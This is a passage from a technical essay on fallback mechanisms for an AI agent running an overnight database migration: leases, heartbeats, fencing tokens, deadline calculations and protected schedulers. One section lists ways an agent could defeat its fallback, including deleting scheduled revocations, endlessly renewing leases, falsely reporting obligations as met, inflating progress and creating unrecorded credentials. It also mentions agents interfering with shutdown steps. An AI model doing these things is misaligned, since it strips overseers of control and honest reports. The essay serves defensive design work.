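*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduces leases for file servers whose clients keep local copies of files. When a client fetches a file, the server guarantees that nobody will change it for, say, 10 seconds without the client's approval. During that time the client can reread its copy without contacting the server. If another user tries to change the file, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If a client has crashed and can't answer, the server waits until that client's lease runs out and then makes the change. The server never has to find out whether the client crashed, and a crashed client delays everyone else by at most 10 seconds.

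A credential service could use the same method for O1. It would issue a credential that works for 15 minutes and extend it at each renewal. If the agent stopped running, the credential would expire without a revocation order. A firewall port or a rented machine usually doesn't expire on its own, so a scheduler has to keep the lease and run the fallback when the lease ends.

The holder has to treat the lease as over slightly before the issuer does. Gray and Cheriton calculate the holder's usable term like this:

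`usable term = term granted − time for the grant to arrive − allowance for clock error`

If the scheduler grants a 900-second lease, the agent can rely on it for only 885 seconds when the message can take 5 seconds to arrive and the clocks may disagree by 10. If the issuer's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, the holder may use a lease that the issuer has already ended. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary renewals. If the issuer sends the term as a duration, the clocks do not need to be synchronised, but they must run at nearly the same rate. Two clocks whose rates differ by one part in a thousand drift apart by 7.2 seconds over O1's two hours.

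A short lease term limits the delay that a dead holder causes, but it requires more renewals. On the system Gray and Cheriton measured, a 10-second term cut the server's traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of what it would be if clients checked before every read. Longer terms saved little more. Renewal traffic hardly matters for one agent working overnight, so the designer can base the term on how long the agent may reasonably go without renewing.

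The scheduler can crash too. A file server that restarts must still honour the leases it granted earlier, and Gray and Cheriton's simplest method is to wait for the longest term it had granted before allowing any changes. Suppose the scheduler is down from 02:00 to 02:05 and misses ten heartbeats from a healthy agent. After restarting, it should give the agent a full new term, because the scheduler's outage caused the silence. It should keep fixed deadlines unchanged, which requires durable timers, such as those in a workflow engine.

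Gray and Cheriton assume that clients check their own leases and stop when the leases expire. Their guarantee does not cover some Byzantine failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily. A language-model agent may ignore an expired lease or never check it, so the gateway has to check the lease at every tool call.

### MQTT: a message lodged in advance

MQTT is a protocol through which devices such as sensors exchange messages via a server, usually called a broker. Under OASIS's standard for MQTT 5.0, a client can leave a "will" with the broker when it connects, made up of a message and the topic under which to publish it. The client also states a keep-alive interval and must send something at least that often, even if only a ping. If the broker receives nothing for one and a half times the interval, it closes the connection and publishes the will to the topic's subscribers. The broker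 can also publish the will sooner if it detects a network error, according to EMQX, which makes MQTT software.

The client can also set how long the broker waits after the connection closes before publishing the will. If the client reconnects and continues its session before the delay ends, the broker does not publish the will. This would suit an agent inside a durable workflow engine. The engine restarts the migration at 03:11, a minute after the crash, so a five-minute delay would prevent an unnecessary fallback.

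A will is only a notice that the client has gone. For O3, the scheduler would have to subscribe to the topic and stop the machines when the message arrived. The broker may also publish the will late, because the standard lets a broker that has failed wait until it restarts. A normal disconnect also deletes the will, which is reasonable for a sensor but wrong for an agent that signs off while its credential is still valid.

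### Trading: orders that the exchange withdraws

A trader who loses the connection to an exchange can't withdraw orders, and prices may move against them in the meantime. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes how its exchange cancels a registered trader's orders when this happens. Each registration pairs a session identifier with a trader identifier. If the exchange receives no message for longer than the client's chosen heartbeat interval, it sends a test request, which any message from the client will satisfy. If nothing arrives by the end of the next interval, the exchange closes the connection and cancels the trader's resting orders, which are those not yet matched. CME Group's *Session Layer* recommends an interval of 30 seconds, so the cancellation comes about a minute after the last message.

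Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* describes a simpler rule, which cancels a member's open orders after two heartbeat intervals without a message. The minimum interval is 5 seconds, so the cancellation could come as little as 10 seconds after the connection is lost. Cboe tells members to choose the interval based on their connection's delay and reliability, because a false alarm cancels every open order.

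CME's documentation is also useful for its account of how cancellation can fail:

- Another trader may fill the order before the cancellation reaches it. The exchange then rejects the cancellation as too late.
- The market may be in a state that allows no cancellations. The fallback runs and fails, and the customer has to cancel the orders after the state changes.
- Orders belonging to an unregistered pair stay in place, even if they came through the same session.
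- The service leaves alone any order that the trader marked as good until cancelled or until a given date.

A person or system must therefore retry a failed fallback. The unregistered pair is like a machine that the agent rented outside the gateway. CME reduces that risk by requiring the service on all sessions of its order-entry system except one kind used for futures and options, according to CME Group's *iLink Functional Specification*.

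### Drones: a procedure carried on board

A drone that loses contact with its pilot can't receive commands, so it has to carry its fallback on board. *UAS Lost Link*, a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines a lost-link procedure as measures, programmed or decided in advance, that keep the aircraft operating safely.

ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes such a fallback for helicopter-style drones that use its open-source autopilot. The operator registers an action in the drone's settings, such as returning to the launch point or landing. By default, the drone takes that action after 5 seconds without a heartbeat from the ground station. If the action is to return but the satellite position is unusable, the drone lands instead. How long a drone waits varies widely between aircraft. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* gives a default of 60 seconds before its drone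 returns.

An on-board fallback would also work for O3. Each rented machine could run a timer that shuts it down if it can't reach the scheduler for an hour, which would limit the rent even if the scheduler failed. But an agent with administrator rights on the machine could disable the timer, so the timer can only supplement the scheduler's own fallback.

The scheduler should start its countdown when the gateway opens the record, rather than at the agent's first heartbeat. If it waited for a heartbeat, an agent that crashed on startup would never trigger the fallback. ArduPilot's failsafe has the same gap, because it stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected.

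The designer also has to decide what happens when contact returns. In PX4, another open-source autopilot, the drone responds to most failures by first hovering or circling for a set time, so that a person can notice and override the failsafe, according to *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* says that an aeroplane running ArduPilot also circles first, and resumes what it was doing if the signal comes back. But once an ArduPilot helicopter drone has begun its lost-link action, it stays in that mode until the pilot changes it, even if the link recovers. In the migration, the gateway could likewise hold the agent's requests during the first few minutes of silence and release them if the agent recovers. Once the fallback has started, a returning agent should need a new authorisation.

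### When the fallback has to start

The ten-minute margin for O1 was a rough figure. The designer can calculate the latest safe start:

`latest start = deadline − worst execution time − time for retries − clock error`

Suppose an order to revoke the credential can take up to 60 seconds before it fails, and the scheduler makes up to three attempts with a 30-second pause after each failure:

| What needs time | Seconds |
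|---|---|
| The first attempt | 60 |
| Two pauses and two more attempts | 180 |
| Checking that the credential no longer works | 30 |
| Clock error | 30 |
| Total | 300 |

The deadline is 120 minutes and 5 of those are reserved, so the fallback has to fire by minute 115. The scheduler is set to fire it at minute 110, which leaves another 5 minutes in case the service is slow. These margins would not cover an hour's outage, so the scheduler should also alert the security officer when the first attempt fails.

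A scheduler that acts only after a period of silence can miss the deadline even if every part works. Suppose it revokes the credential only after two minutes without a heartbeat. If the agent stops at minute 114, the scheduler starts the revocation at minute 116, and the revocation may not finish until minute 121. The scheduler should therefore fire at the end of the tolerated silence or at the latest safe start, whichever comes first.

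The same calculation shows a problem with O4. If the agent has damaged the old database, restoring the order history from a snapshot takes an hour. Suppose comparing the tables afterwards takes 20 minutes and the designer reserves 10 minutes for retries. The recovery manager then has to begin by 04:30 to reopen the shop at 06:00, but the designer set 05:00 as the time to give up.

Moving the limit to 04:30 every night would waste half an hour when the old database is intact. PX4 handles a similar problem better. It can turn a drone back at a fixed flight time, but it also estimates how much flying the battery still allows, and by default turns back when just enough remains to return and land. The recovery manager could likewise keep a running estimate of how long undoing the migration would take. While the old database is intact, the estimate includes only the 20-minute comparison and the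 reserve. If the agent deletes the order history, the estimate rises by an hour and the latest time to start the undo moves earlier.

### How many missed heartbeats to allow

Suppose the agent sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds, and the infrastructure fires the fallback when four in a row don't arrive. If the network loses 1% of heartbeats independently, the probability of losing a given run of four is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. Between 01:30 and 06:00 the agent sends 540 heartbeats, which contain 537 overlapping runs of four, so the chance of a false alarm on any one night is at most about 1 in 186,000. The infrastructure detects a crash 90 to 120 seconds after it happens, plus the time allowed for a late message.

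These odds are misleading because whatever causes one missed heartbeat usually causes several in a row. A three-minute network fault loses about six. Heartbeats can also stop even when the network is working. If the agent loop sends them, it can't send any while it waits for the model, so a reply that takes longer than two minutes blocks at least four.

If one model call in 200 takes that long and the agent makes 300 calls during the night, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. Allowing a fifth miss would help only with replies that take between 2 and 2.5 minutes. The designer needs the distribution of a healthy agent's pauses, including those caused by long model calls and slow tools, and should set the tolerated silence well above the longest pause.

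Another remedy is to send heartbeats from a background thread, a part of the program that runs alongside the loop. The heartbeats then continue during a long model call, which avoids false alarms. But they also continue if the loop has stopped doing anything useful, so that failure can go unnoticed.

### Why a slow agent looks like a dead one

No timeout can eliminate false alarms if the network is asynchronous, meaning that messages and computations can take arbitrarily long. Suppose the agent dies at 03:10 one night. On another night it keeps working, but a network fault delays all its messages from 03:10 until 04:00. At 03:30 the scheduler has received the same messages on both nights, so any rule that declares the agent dead on the first night must also declare it dead on the second. Waiting until 03:45 wouldn't help, and a scheduler that waited forever would never act on the night the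 agent died.

The computer scientists Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg dealt with this problem by studying failure detectors that can make mistakes, which may suspect a working process and later withdraw the suspicion. They describe a detector by its completeness (whether it eventually suspects every crashed process) and its accuracy (how well it avoids suspecting working ones). With a short timeout, a detector finds crashes quickly but suspects more healthy agents.

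Real networks are usually fast, so timeouts are still useful. But an agent that times out may still be working, so the designer has to consider what happens if the fallback runs at the same time.

For O1 the damage is very small, since an early or repeated revocation loses at most some of the agent's work. The damage can be much greater when the agent and the fallback take opposite actions. Suppose the agent finishes copying and asks to switch traffic to the new database, but the request gets stuck in the network. The recovery manager concludes that the agent is dead and reopens the shop on the old database, where customers place orders. Then the agent's request arrives and moves the traffic to the new database, which has none of those orders.

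One remedy is the gateway's record of the migration's direction, which lets only one of the two acts go ahead. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) models part of Denmark's study grant procedure in a similar way. A case manager asks a student for medical information and sets a deadline. If the student sends the information or asks for an extension in time, the engine excludes the event "Deadline expired". Otherwise the engine executes that event exactly at the deadline, and the student can no longer do either. This works because every act passes through one engine. But an agent's request may already have left the gateway when the agent's time runs out, so something closer to the traffic switch has to stop it.

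### Fencing tokens

A fencing token is a number that the infrastructure issues with each lease and increases each time it gives the task to a new holder. The holder attaches the token to every request. The system that receives the requests remembers the highest token it has seen and refuses any request with a lower one. With tokens, the stuck request does no harm:

| Time | What happens | Highest token at the traffic switch |
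|---|---|---|
| 03:55 | The agent renews its 15-minute lease, which carries token 7 | 7 |
| 04:00 | The agent asks to switch traffic, but the request gets stuck | 7 |
| 04:10 | The lease expires, and the recovery manager takes token 8 and registers it with the traffic switch | 8 |
| 04:30 | The recovery manager finishes checking the old database and reopens the shop | 8 |
| 04:35 | The agent's request arrives with token 7, and the traffic switch refuses it | 8 |

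The recovery manager registers its token before it does anything else. If it waited until 04:30, the agent's request could get through during the 20-minute check. It also has to register the token with every system the agent could change, because a traffic switch that rejects requests with token 7 doesn't prevent a late deletion in the old database. If a late request succeeds before a system receives the new token, the recovery manager will see the effect when it inspects the systems afterwards.

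The receiving system has to check the token and perform the act as a single step. Otherwise it could accept token 7, pause while token 8 arrives, and then carry out the old request.

Many cloud services don't accept fencing tokens. The gateway can check the token for them, but it can't recall a request it has already forwarded. The designer can put a small program directly in front of the service to check tokens or, if the service guarantees a limit on how long a request can remain in progress, wait past that limit before firing the fallback. Revoking the agent's credential also blocks late requests if the service checks the credential when it performs the act. MQTT has a comparable rule for connections. If a second client connects under an identifier already in use, the broker disconnects the first, so two copies of a program can't both stay connected under the same identifier.

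### When the agent is active but makes no progress

An agent can keep sending heartbeats without making any progress. When a model repeatedly queries the misnamed table `clients`, for example, the process is healthy, every model call returns promptly, and the heartbeats arrive on time. Gray and Cheriton noticed a milder version of this in file servers, where a client that renews its leases automatically keeps renewing them even when it is idle and nobody is reading the files.

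The designer can compare three signals the infrastructure might use:

| What the agent is doing | Heartbeat from the agent loop | Heartbeat from a background thread | Newly verified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying data normally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting for a long model reply | No | Yes | Not for some minutes |
| Repeating a call that always fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nothing, because its process has crashed | No | No | No |

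Only the last column distinguishes the agent that repeats a failing call from the one that copies normally. If a fallback should run when work has stopped, the scheduler should therefore renew the lease only when it has evidence of progress. A request from the agent isn't enough, and neither is its report that it has copied another table.

In the migration, the copying tool finished 20 of its 40 batches between 01:35 and 03:10, about one every five minutes. The designer could set a 15-minute lease that renews whenever a script confirms that another batch in the new database matches the original. An agent stuck on `clients` would lose its lease 15 minutes after its last confirmed batch. After the crash at 03:10, the lease would expire by 03:25 unless the workflow engine restarted the agent and it finished another batch.

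The measure of progress should be hard to inflate. If the script counted every matching batch, an agent could delete batch 12 and copy it again to gain another 15 minutes, so the script should count only batches it has not confirmed before. This also limits renewals to 40. But an agent that finished each batch just before the lease expired could still take ten hours, so the infrastructure also needs a fixed deadline, and perhaps limits on how often an agent may renew.

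Some useful work produces no batches. An agent may spend 20 minutes finding out why the new database rejects a table, and the scheduler can't distinguish this from aimless repetition. The designer could allow one 15-minute extension without verified progress and require a person to approve any more. A looser rule would interrupt useful work less often but let a stuck agent hold the machines for longer.

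### Choosing between silence and a fixed deadline

A fixed deadline triggers the fallback at the same time whether the agent has crashed, is stuck or is working well, and heartbeats can't postpone it. But it can interrupt useful work, and after an early crash it may leave a dangerous or costly condition in place for hours. A fallback triggered by silence reacts faster to a crash, but it produces false alarms and never fires if the agent keeps sending the required signal.

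| | Main trigger | What silence adds |
|---|---|---|
| O1: revoke the credential | Fixed deadline, firing by minute 115 | Earlier revocation if no restart succeeds |
| O2: close the port | Fixed deadline, with its own reserve | Earlier closure if no restart succeeds |
| O3: stop the machines | 15 minutes without verified progress | It is the main trigger, with 07:00 as the latest time |
| O4: reopen the shop | Fixed deadline of 06:00, less the time for recovery | An earlier start to the checks |

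O1 and O2 need a fixed deadline because a valid credential and an open port are dangerous even while the agent is working normally, and a hijacked agent could keep sending normal heartbeats. A fallback that fires when heartbeats stop can also shorten the exposure after a crash. If the agent died at 01:40 and nothing restarted it, a 15-minute lease would end at 01:55, and the scheduler could revoke the credential 85 minutes before the 03:20 timer. The lease must be long enough for the workflow engine to restart the agent, because the restarted agent needs the same credential and port.

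For O3, the cost depends on how long the machines run without doing useful work, so lack of progress is the natural trigger. After the crash at 03:10, stopping the four machines at 03:25 instead of 07:00 saves about 14 machine-hours of rent. A false alarm interrupts the copy, but the machines keep their disks, so the agent can resume the copy when they restart.

O4 is due at 06:00 because customers expect the shop to open then. The agent's silence at 03:10 doesn't change that deadline, but it is a reason for the recovery manager to take over early, inspect the databases and work out how long a restoration would take. The recovery manager should reopen the shop before 06:00 only if it has first used a new fencing token to shut out the agent, which may still be running and about to switch the traffic.

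## Keeping the agent from cancelling or altering its fallback

A fallback can't run if the agent deletes it first. Suppose the shop runs its scheduler in the same cloud account as its databases, and the credential in O1 gives the agent administrator rights over that account. The gateway keeps the password but passes on any cloud command that the credential permits. The agent can then delete the order that would revoke its credential at 03:20.

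Language-model agents have interfered with timers and shutdown steps they could access. An agent can also break a fallback by accident, because a revocation order that has never run can look like clutter. The designer needs the same defences in both cases.

### Six ways to defeat a fallback

For O1, the agent could defeat the fallback in these ways:

| | By accident | On purpose | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
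| Delete it | The agent clears out old schedules, including the revocation | The agent deletes the revocation | A separate account and identity for the scheduler |
| Change its parameters | A script "corrects" the time zone of every schedule and moves 03:20 to 04:20 | The agent moves the revocation to next year | Changes that can only bring the deadline forward |
| Renew without end | A retry loop renews the credential's lease at every attempt | The agent renews the lease all night | A cap on total renewals |
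| Mark the obligation as met | The agent revokes yesterday's credential and reports success | The agent writes "fulfilled" in the record | Proof from the credential service |
| Remove its access | The agent deletes an unused role that the scheduler needs | The agent strips the role of its permissions | A policy set from outside the account |
| Change its target | The agent replaces a faulty credential, but the order still names the old one | The agent creates a second credential before the first one ends | The service's own ID, and no new credentials except through the gateway |

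A role here is a set of permissions that a program can take on.

The failure in the last row is easy to miss because the fallback appears to work. The scheduler revokes `migration-17` on time, the service confirms it, and the agent continues with another credential that was never recorded. The gateway should copy the credential's ID from the service's reply, never from the agent, and refuse commands that create credentials in any other way.

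The security officer should get an alert whenever anyone changes a schedule, a record or the scheduler's role. The alerts have to leave the agent's account at once, or the agent could switch them off. Alerts don't undo a change, so the scheduler's account should also compare the open records with the registered schedules every minute and recreate any missing schedules.

### Moving the scheduler out of the agent's account

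Amazon's EventBridge Scheduler runs a chosen action at a set time. According to AWS's *Using identity-based policies in EventBridge Scheduler*, users can't create or modify schedules by default. Permissions to read, create, update and delete schedules are separate, so a company can let the gateway create a schedule without letting it delete one. But an agent with full administrator rights has these permissions or can grant them to itself.

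Some details of the service matter for a review:

- Deleting a group of schedules deletes every schedule in it. This also requires permission to delete the individual schedules, so withholding that permission blocks both routes.
- Updating a schedule requires permission to pass a role to the scheduler, but deleting one doesn't, as AWS lists. A designer who withholds only the right to pass roles prevents edits but not deletion.
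- Some cloud resources can carry a policy of their own about who may use them. AWS's *How EventBridge Scheduler works with IAM* shows that the scheduler doesn't support such policies, so a schedule can't carry its own protection.
- Several of AWS's example policies grant access to one named schedule, but a note on the same page calls that form invalid. The designer should test any policy that depends on it.

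The simplest defence is to run the scheduler in a second account where the agent has no identity. But the scheduler still has to revoke a credential in the shop's account, so it needs a role there, and the agent could delete that role.

A service control policy can prevent this. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* describes these policies as limits on what users and roles in an organisation's member accounts can do. They apply even to administrators and the root user, the login with the widest powers over an account. The company attaches them from its AWS management account, which governs the member accounts. A policy that forbids changes to the scheduler's role would therefore stop the agent from changing it, despite the agent's administrator rights.

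These policies don't bind the management account, so the agent must never hold a credential for it. They also don't bind service-linked roles, through which Amazon's own services act. If someone disables this type of policy for the organisation, AWS detaches all the policies of that type, and enabling it again doesn't reattach them. A reviewer should therefore check that the policy is still attached on the night of the migration.

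### A record that nobody can rewrite

The scheduler reads the deadline and the credential's ID from the O1 record, so an agent that can edit the record doesn't need to touch the schedule. Write-once storage lets programs add records but not change them. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for Amazon's version:

- In governance mode, a user with a special permission can delete a locked record or alter its lock. The request must ask for this explicitly, but AWS's web console includes that request by default. An administrator who holds the permission can therefore delete a record without noticing that it was locked.
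- In compliance mode, nobody can delete or overwrite the record before its retention period ends, including the root user. Users can extend the period but not shorten it. The only way to delete the record early is to delete the whole account.

Governance mode gives little protection against an agent that administers the account. Compliance mode is much stronger, but the records should still be in the scheduler's account, which the agent can't delete.

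Even compliance mode protects only one version of a record. The agent could write a newer version with a deadline next year, or issue an ordinary delete request. AWS would report that the deletion succeeded and hide the record behind a marker, although the locked version would still exist. A scheduler that reads only the latest version would miss the real deadline, so it should read every version and apply fixed rules about which entries count. For O1 the main rule is:

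`revocation time = earliest time in any valid entry`

Suppose the agent can add entries through the gateway, which labels each one with its author:

| Time | Entry | Author | What the scheduler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:30:00 | Revoke `migration-17` at 03:20 | Gateway | Sets the revocation for 03:20 |
| 01:30:02 | The service's ID is C17 | Gateway | Adds C17 to the revocation order |
| 02:10 | Revoke at 05:20 | Agent | Keeps 03:20 and alerts the security officer |
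| 02:25 | Revoke at 03:00 | Agent | Moves the revocation to 03:00 |
| 02:40 | Obligation fulfilled | Agent | Asks the service, finds C17 still valid and keeps 03:00 |
| 02:45 | Waived by the security officer | Agent | Finds no signature from the officer and sends another alert |
| 03:00 | C17 revoked | Scheduler | Closes the record after the service confirms |

An agent that finishes early can bring the revocation forward, but nothing it writes can delay the revocation. This rule suits O1 because an early revocation does little harm. It would be wrong for a fallback that deletes data, because an earlier deadline leaves less time to discover a mistake.

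Software that is supposed to let users only tighten a setting may also let them loosen it. Bodley (2021) reported that rgw, storage software that offers Amazon's interface, let users change a record from compliance mode to governance mode and then delete it, when it should have stayed locked. A designer should try to loosen each setting before relying on it.

### Capping renewals and controlling waivers

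A credential that expires by itself leaves no revocation order for the agent to delete. But if the agent can renew it, the agent can keep it indefinitely, so the credential service needs a final time that renewals can't pass. With a 15-minute lease, the rule for O1 would be:

`new expiry = the earlier of (time of renewal + 15 minutes) and 03:20`

A renewal at 02:00 lasts until 02:15, but one at 03:10 lasts only until 03:20 because of the cap. The cap should apply to the whole task, not to each credential. Otherwise the agent could let `migration-17` expire, request `migration-18` and get another 110 minutes. A replacement credential should inherit the end time of the one it replaces.

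If the copy needs three hours, someone other than the agent has to approve the extra time. An extension releases the agent from part of its obligation, so it needs the same authority as a waiver. The agent also can't repeal its own obligation in Minsky and Ungureanu's design. For O1, the security officer could sign a waiver with a key stored outside the agent's account. The waiver should name C17, so that the agent can't reuse it for another credential, and include an end time.

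The agent may request a waiver, but the officer shouldn't have to rely on that request alone. A message that reads "copy 95% complete, revocation will corrupt the database" might be wrong. The officer's screen should show how many batches the script has confirmed, taken from the infrastructure's own log.

### Why a Kubernetes finalizer is easy to remove

Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, has a feature that resembles a registered fallback. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* describes a finalizer as a key on an object that delays the object's deletion until a cleanup has happened. Suppose each rented machine in O3 had a Kubernetes object with a finalizer called `shop.example/release-machine`:

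1. Someone asks Kubernetes to delete the object.
2. Kubernetes marks the object with the time of the request but keeps it.
3. A controller, a program that watches for this mark, releases the machine and removes the finalizer.
4. Once no finalizers are left, Kubernetes deletes the object.

After the deletion request, nobody can change the recorded time, add a finalizer or restore the object. But anyone with permission to edit the object can remove an existing finalizer, as Kubernetes (2021) demonstrates with a patch command. The object then disappears while the machine keeps running. GitOps Promoter's *Finalizers*, the documentation of a tool built on Kubernetes, warns that the server then drops the object's cleanup obligations without carrying them out.

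People often have an innocent reason to remove finalizers by hand. If the controller is down, the deletion hangs. Kopf's *kubectl freezes on object deletion*, a help page for developers of such controllers, suggests restarting the controller and also gives a command that empties the list of finalizers. An agent told to fix a stuck deletion could find this command in the documentation and leave four machines running up charges. Kubernetes advises against removing finalizers by hand unless someone has achieved their purpose another way.

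A finalizer also has no deadline. It takes effect only after a deletion request, and an agent that died at 03:10 will never make one. For O3 it could be a useful extra check, provided the agent can't edit the objects and the scheduler requests the deletion at the deadline.

The mechanisms protect different parts of a fallback, so a designer will probably need more than one:

| Mechanism | What it protects | Who or what can still defeat it |
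|---|---|---|
| EventBridge Scheduler permissions | The scheduled action | Anyone with permission to delete schedules |
| Service control policy | The scheduler's role in the agent's account | The management account |
| Object Lock, governance mode | One version of a record | Anyone with the bypass permission |
| Object Lock, compliance mode | One version of a record | Deletion of the account, or a newer version that misleads a careless reader |
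| Kubernetes finalizer | The cleanup before an object disappears | Anyone who can edit the object |

### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which the agent can't call, change or prevent the step that ends an overdue contract. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through tools that the Airlock operates. A contract sets out a goal, the conditions for ending, and clauses that must hold at every moment. With each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call keeps the clauses true. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock makes the call only if the proof is correct.

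Their paper calls the statement that the agent must prove an "obligation", which differs from an act that becomes due later. Leaving out the changes that can happen while the proof is checked, it amounts to this:

```
FOR EVERY state s that fits what the agent has seen and obeys the clauses:
  the tool's model covers a call made in s, and
  every state the call could lead to also obeys the clauses
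```

Because the condition covers every state the call could lead to, the agent can't rely on a favourable reply from a service.

The Airlock runs this control step by itself between the agent's calls, so the fallback doesn't depend on the agent. If waiting any longer could leave too little time to close the contract by its deadline, the step ends the contract and carries out the agreed termination, such as a refund.

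In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent must book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa within 30 days. The Airlock holds a €300 fee. When the agent claims the fee while the visa is still pending, the Airlock rejects the claim because the agent can't prove it has reached the goal. If the 30 days run out, the Airlock refunds the family.

The agent also asks a second time for a better rating of a hotel that pays the agent's employer a commission, and the Airlock returns the rating already on record. A refused waiver request should likewise stay refused until the infrastructure has new evidence. Otherwise, if an officer wrongly approves one request in 20, an agent that asks ten times has about a 40% chance of getting a waiver (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming each decision is independent.

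Ciliberto and colleagues prove four guarantees, which hold even for a malicious agent:

- The protection that the clauses express holds from the start of the contract until it closes.
- If the Airlock pays out, the goal had been met when the payment began.
- If the Airlock terminates the contract, it has found one of the agreed conditions for doing so.
- If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

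The last guarantee covers only the start of the fallback. For O1, it would ensure that the Airlock starts the revocation in time, but not that the credential service carries it out. The designer could add a clause that the credential is never valid after 03:30, but would then have to show that the control step can always revoke it by then. That requires a separate guarantee from the credential service, because a proof about the agent can't establish how the service will behave.

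The agent also has to prove that a call can't run past the deadline, because the Airlock waits for each call to return before it runs the control step again. A single call that copies the whole database with no time limit would fail this test, but copying in 40 batches, each with a time limit, could pass.

The guarantees rest on seven assumptions:

1. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. The models of the tools cover everything that the tools can do.
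3. The control step starts the contract in an acceptable state and keeps it in one.
4. The Airlock runs as specified.
5. The Airlock's records match the world.
6. The clauses are sufficient for the protection that the parties want.
7. The agent can act only through the Airlock.

An agent with administrator rights over the account that hosts the Airlock would break the last assumption, since it could delete the Airlock. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials, and no network route except perhaps to the agent's model. In the migration, the Airlock would hold the administrator credential and give the agent narrow tools for copying a batch or opening a port. Even this elaborate system depends on keeping the agent and the fallback apart, which the shop can do without any proofs.

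The developers checked their mathematics with the proof assistant Lean, but they report no measurements of how often agents can find the required proofs in time or what this costs. The paper covers only one agent under one contract. For six obligations on one night, a separate account and a short list of rules are easier to build and review than proofs. Proofs become more attractive when two companies that don't trust each other need the same guarantee.

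### When a fallback that nobody can stop would do harm

All these defences make it harder to stop a fallback, including one that is about to do damage. Under the first draft of O3, a perfectly protected fallback could erase the only copy of the order history at 07:00, and the engineers would be unable to stop it.

Amazon's backup service shows how long such a mistake can last. According to AWS, a store of backups locked in compliance mode has a grace period of at least 72 hours. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove the lock while the store contains backups, and a backup marked "Always" stays forever. In AWS re:Post's *Job retention "Forever" in Compliance vault lock*, a user asks how to remove a backup marked this way by mistake, and a reply explains that nobody can change the setting. Closing the account does remove the contents after 90 days. This mistake costs storage fees,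 but with the draft of O3 the shop would lose its order history.

If the shop locks a snapshot of the old database on the evening of the migration, the grace time will still be running that night, and an agent with administrator rights can remove the lock. The snapshot therefore has to go into a store whose grace time has already ended.

A bounded delay gives people time to intervene. An engineer might be allowed to postpone the machines' release once, by up to 24 hours. If each of the four machines costs €2 an hour, the delay costs at most €192. For O1, any delay leaves the customer data exposed for longer. The designer should assume that every permitted delay will happen and subtract it from the deadline. If the officer may postpone the revocation by 30 minutes, the scheduler should be set for minute 80 instead of minute 110.

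Requiring a second approver guards against one person's mistake or misuse of authority. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly approve a waiver 10% of the time. If they judge independently, both will do so only 1% of the time, but if both rely on the agent's summary, they could both be wrong close to 10% of the time. Requiring a second approver also makes it harder to stop a harmful fallback. If two engineers each have an independent 70% chance of answering a call within 20 minutes, the chance that both will answer in time is only 49%. One person should therefore be able to pause a destructive fallback for a limited time, but cancelling it should require two.

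Making the first action reversible is usually better than either, because it works even when nobody answers. If the scheduler only stops the machines and keeps their disks, there is little reason to let anyone prevent it. But the agent must not be able to reverse the action, because an agent that can restart the machines or reactivate a suspended credential can undo the fallback a minute after it runs. The permission to reverse it should belong to the engineer or officer named in the record.

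For O3, the scheduler could stop the machines without asking anyone and delete the disks a week later. During that week, one engineer could pause the deletion once for another week, and two engineers together could cancel it. For O1, the revocation should run at its set time unless the security officer has already signed an extension, because the worst it is likely to do is interrupt a copy.

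## Passing on what a fixed action cannot finish

When the scheduler stops the four rented machines and keeps their disks, somebody still has to decide what to do with the data. Several fallbacks in the migration leave a decision like this open, and the infrastructure has to pass it on. But before running a fallback, the infrastructure should check that the action is still right.

### Checking the facts again before acting

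A designer may register a fallback in the evening, and the facts behind it may change before it runs the next morning. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with an insurance claim. An agent is allowed to approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review, and it approves one of $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior approval. The agent's approval was valid when given, but paying on it now would break the rule.

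Their design distinguishes an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is a controller's permission to act on it:

1. When the controller grants an allowance, it stores every input to the decision, including the amount, the threshold and the version of the policy.
2. Later events go into a log. If one of them changes a stored input, the controller withdraws the allowance and decides again. Unrelated events have no effect.
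3. Just before the payment, the software that sends it asks the controller whether the allowance is still current. No event can enter the log between this check and the payment.

If the estimate later returned to $4,800, the old allowance would stay invalid and the controller would have to issue a new one.

Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that a simple check of the amount would also catch the $7,200. Stored inputs are more useful when an approval depends on several facts. In their other example, a senior underwriter approves a property policy after reviewing three exceptions to the guidelines, and an inspector then reports a fourth. The approval is still on file and the underwriter had the authority to give it, but she never considered the fourth exception.

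A fallback can carry a similar list of facts, along with an alternative in case they no longer hold:

| Fallback | Facts to check at firing time | If they no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| O1: revoke the credential | None | Not applicable |
| O3: stop the machines | Their disks survive a stop | Cut their network access and leave them running |
| O4: reopen the shop | Traffic goes to a database that passed the comparison | Reopen the shop read-only |
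| O5: send the prepared notice | The order is still missing | Cancel the notice |
| Rollback: delete the partial copy | The copy holds nothing that the old database lacks | Keep the copy |

The check has to come immediately before the act. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an October 2025 failure in which the check came too early. A program that updates network addresses checked only at the start that its plan was newer than the last one applied. During the long delays that followed, a second program applied a newer plan. The first program then overwrote that plan with its own older one, which a clean-up process deleted because it was out of date. This left the DynamoDB database service without any addresses in one region. The automation couldn't repair this, and engineers took more than two and a half hours to restore the addresses.

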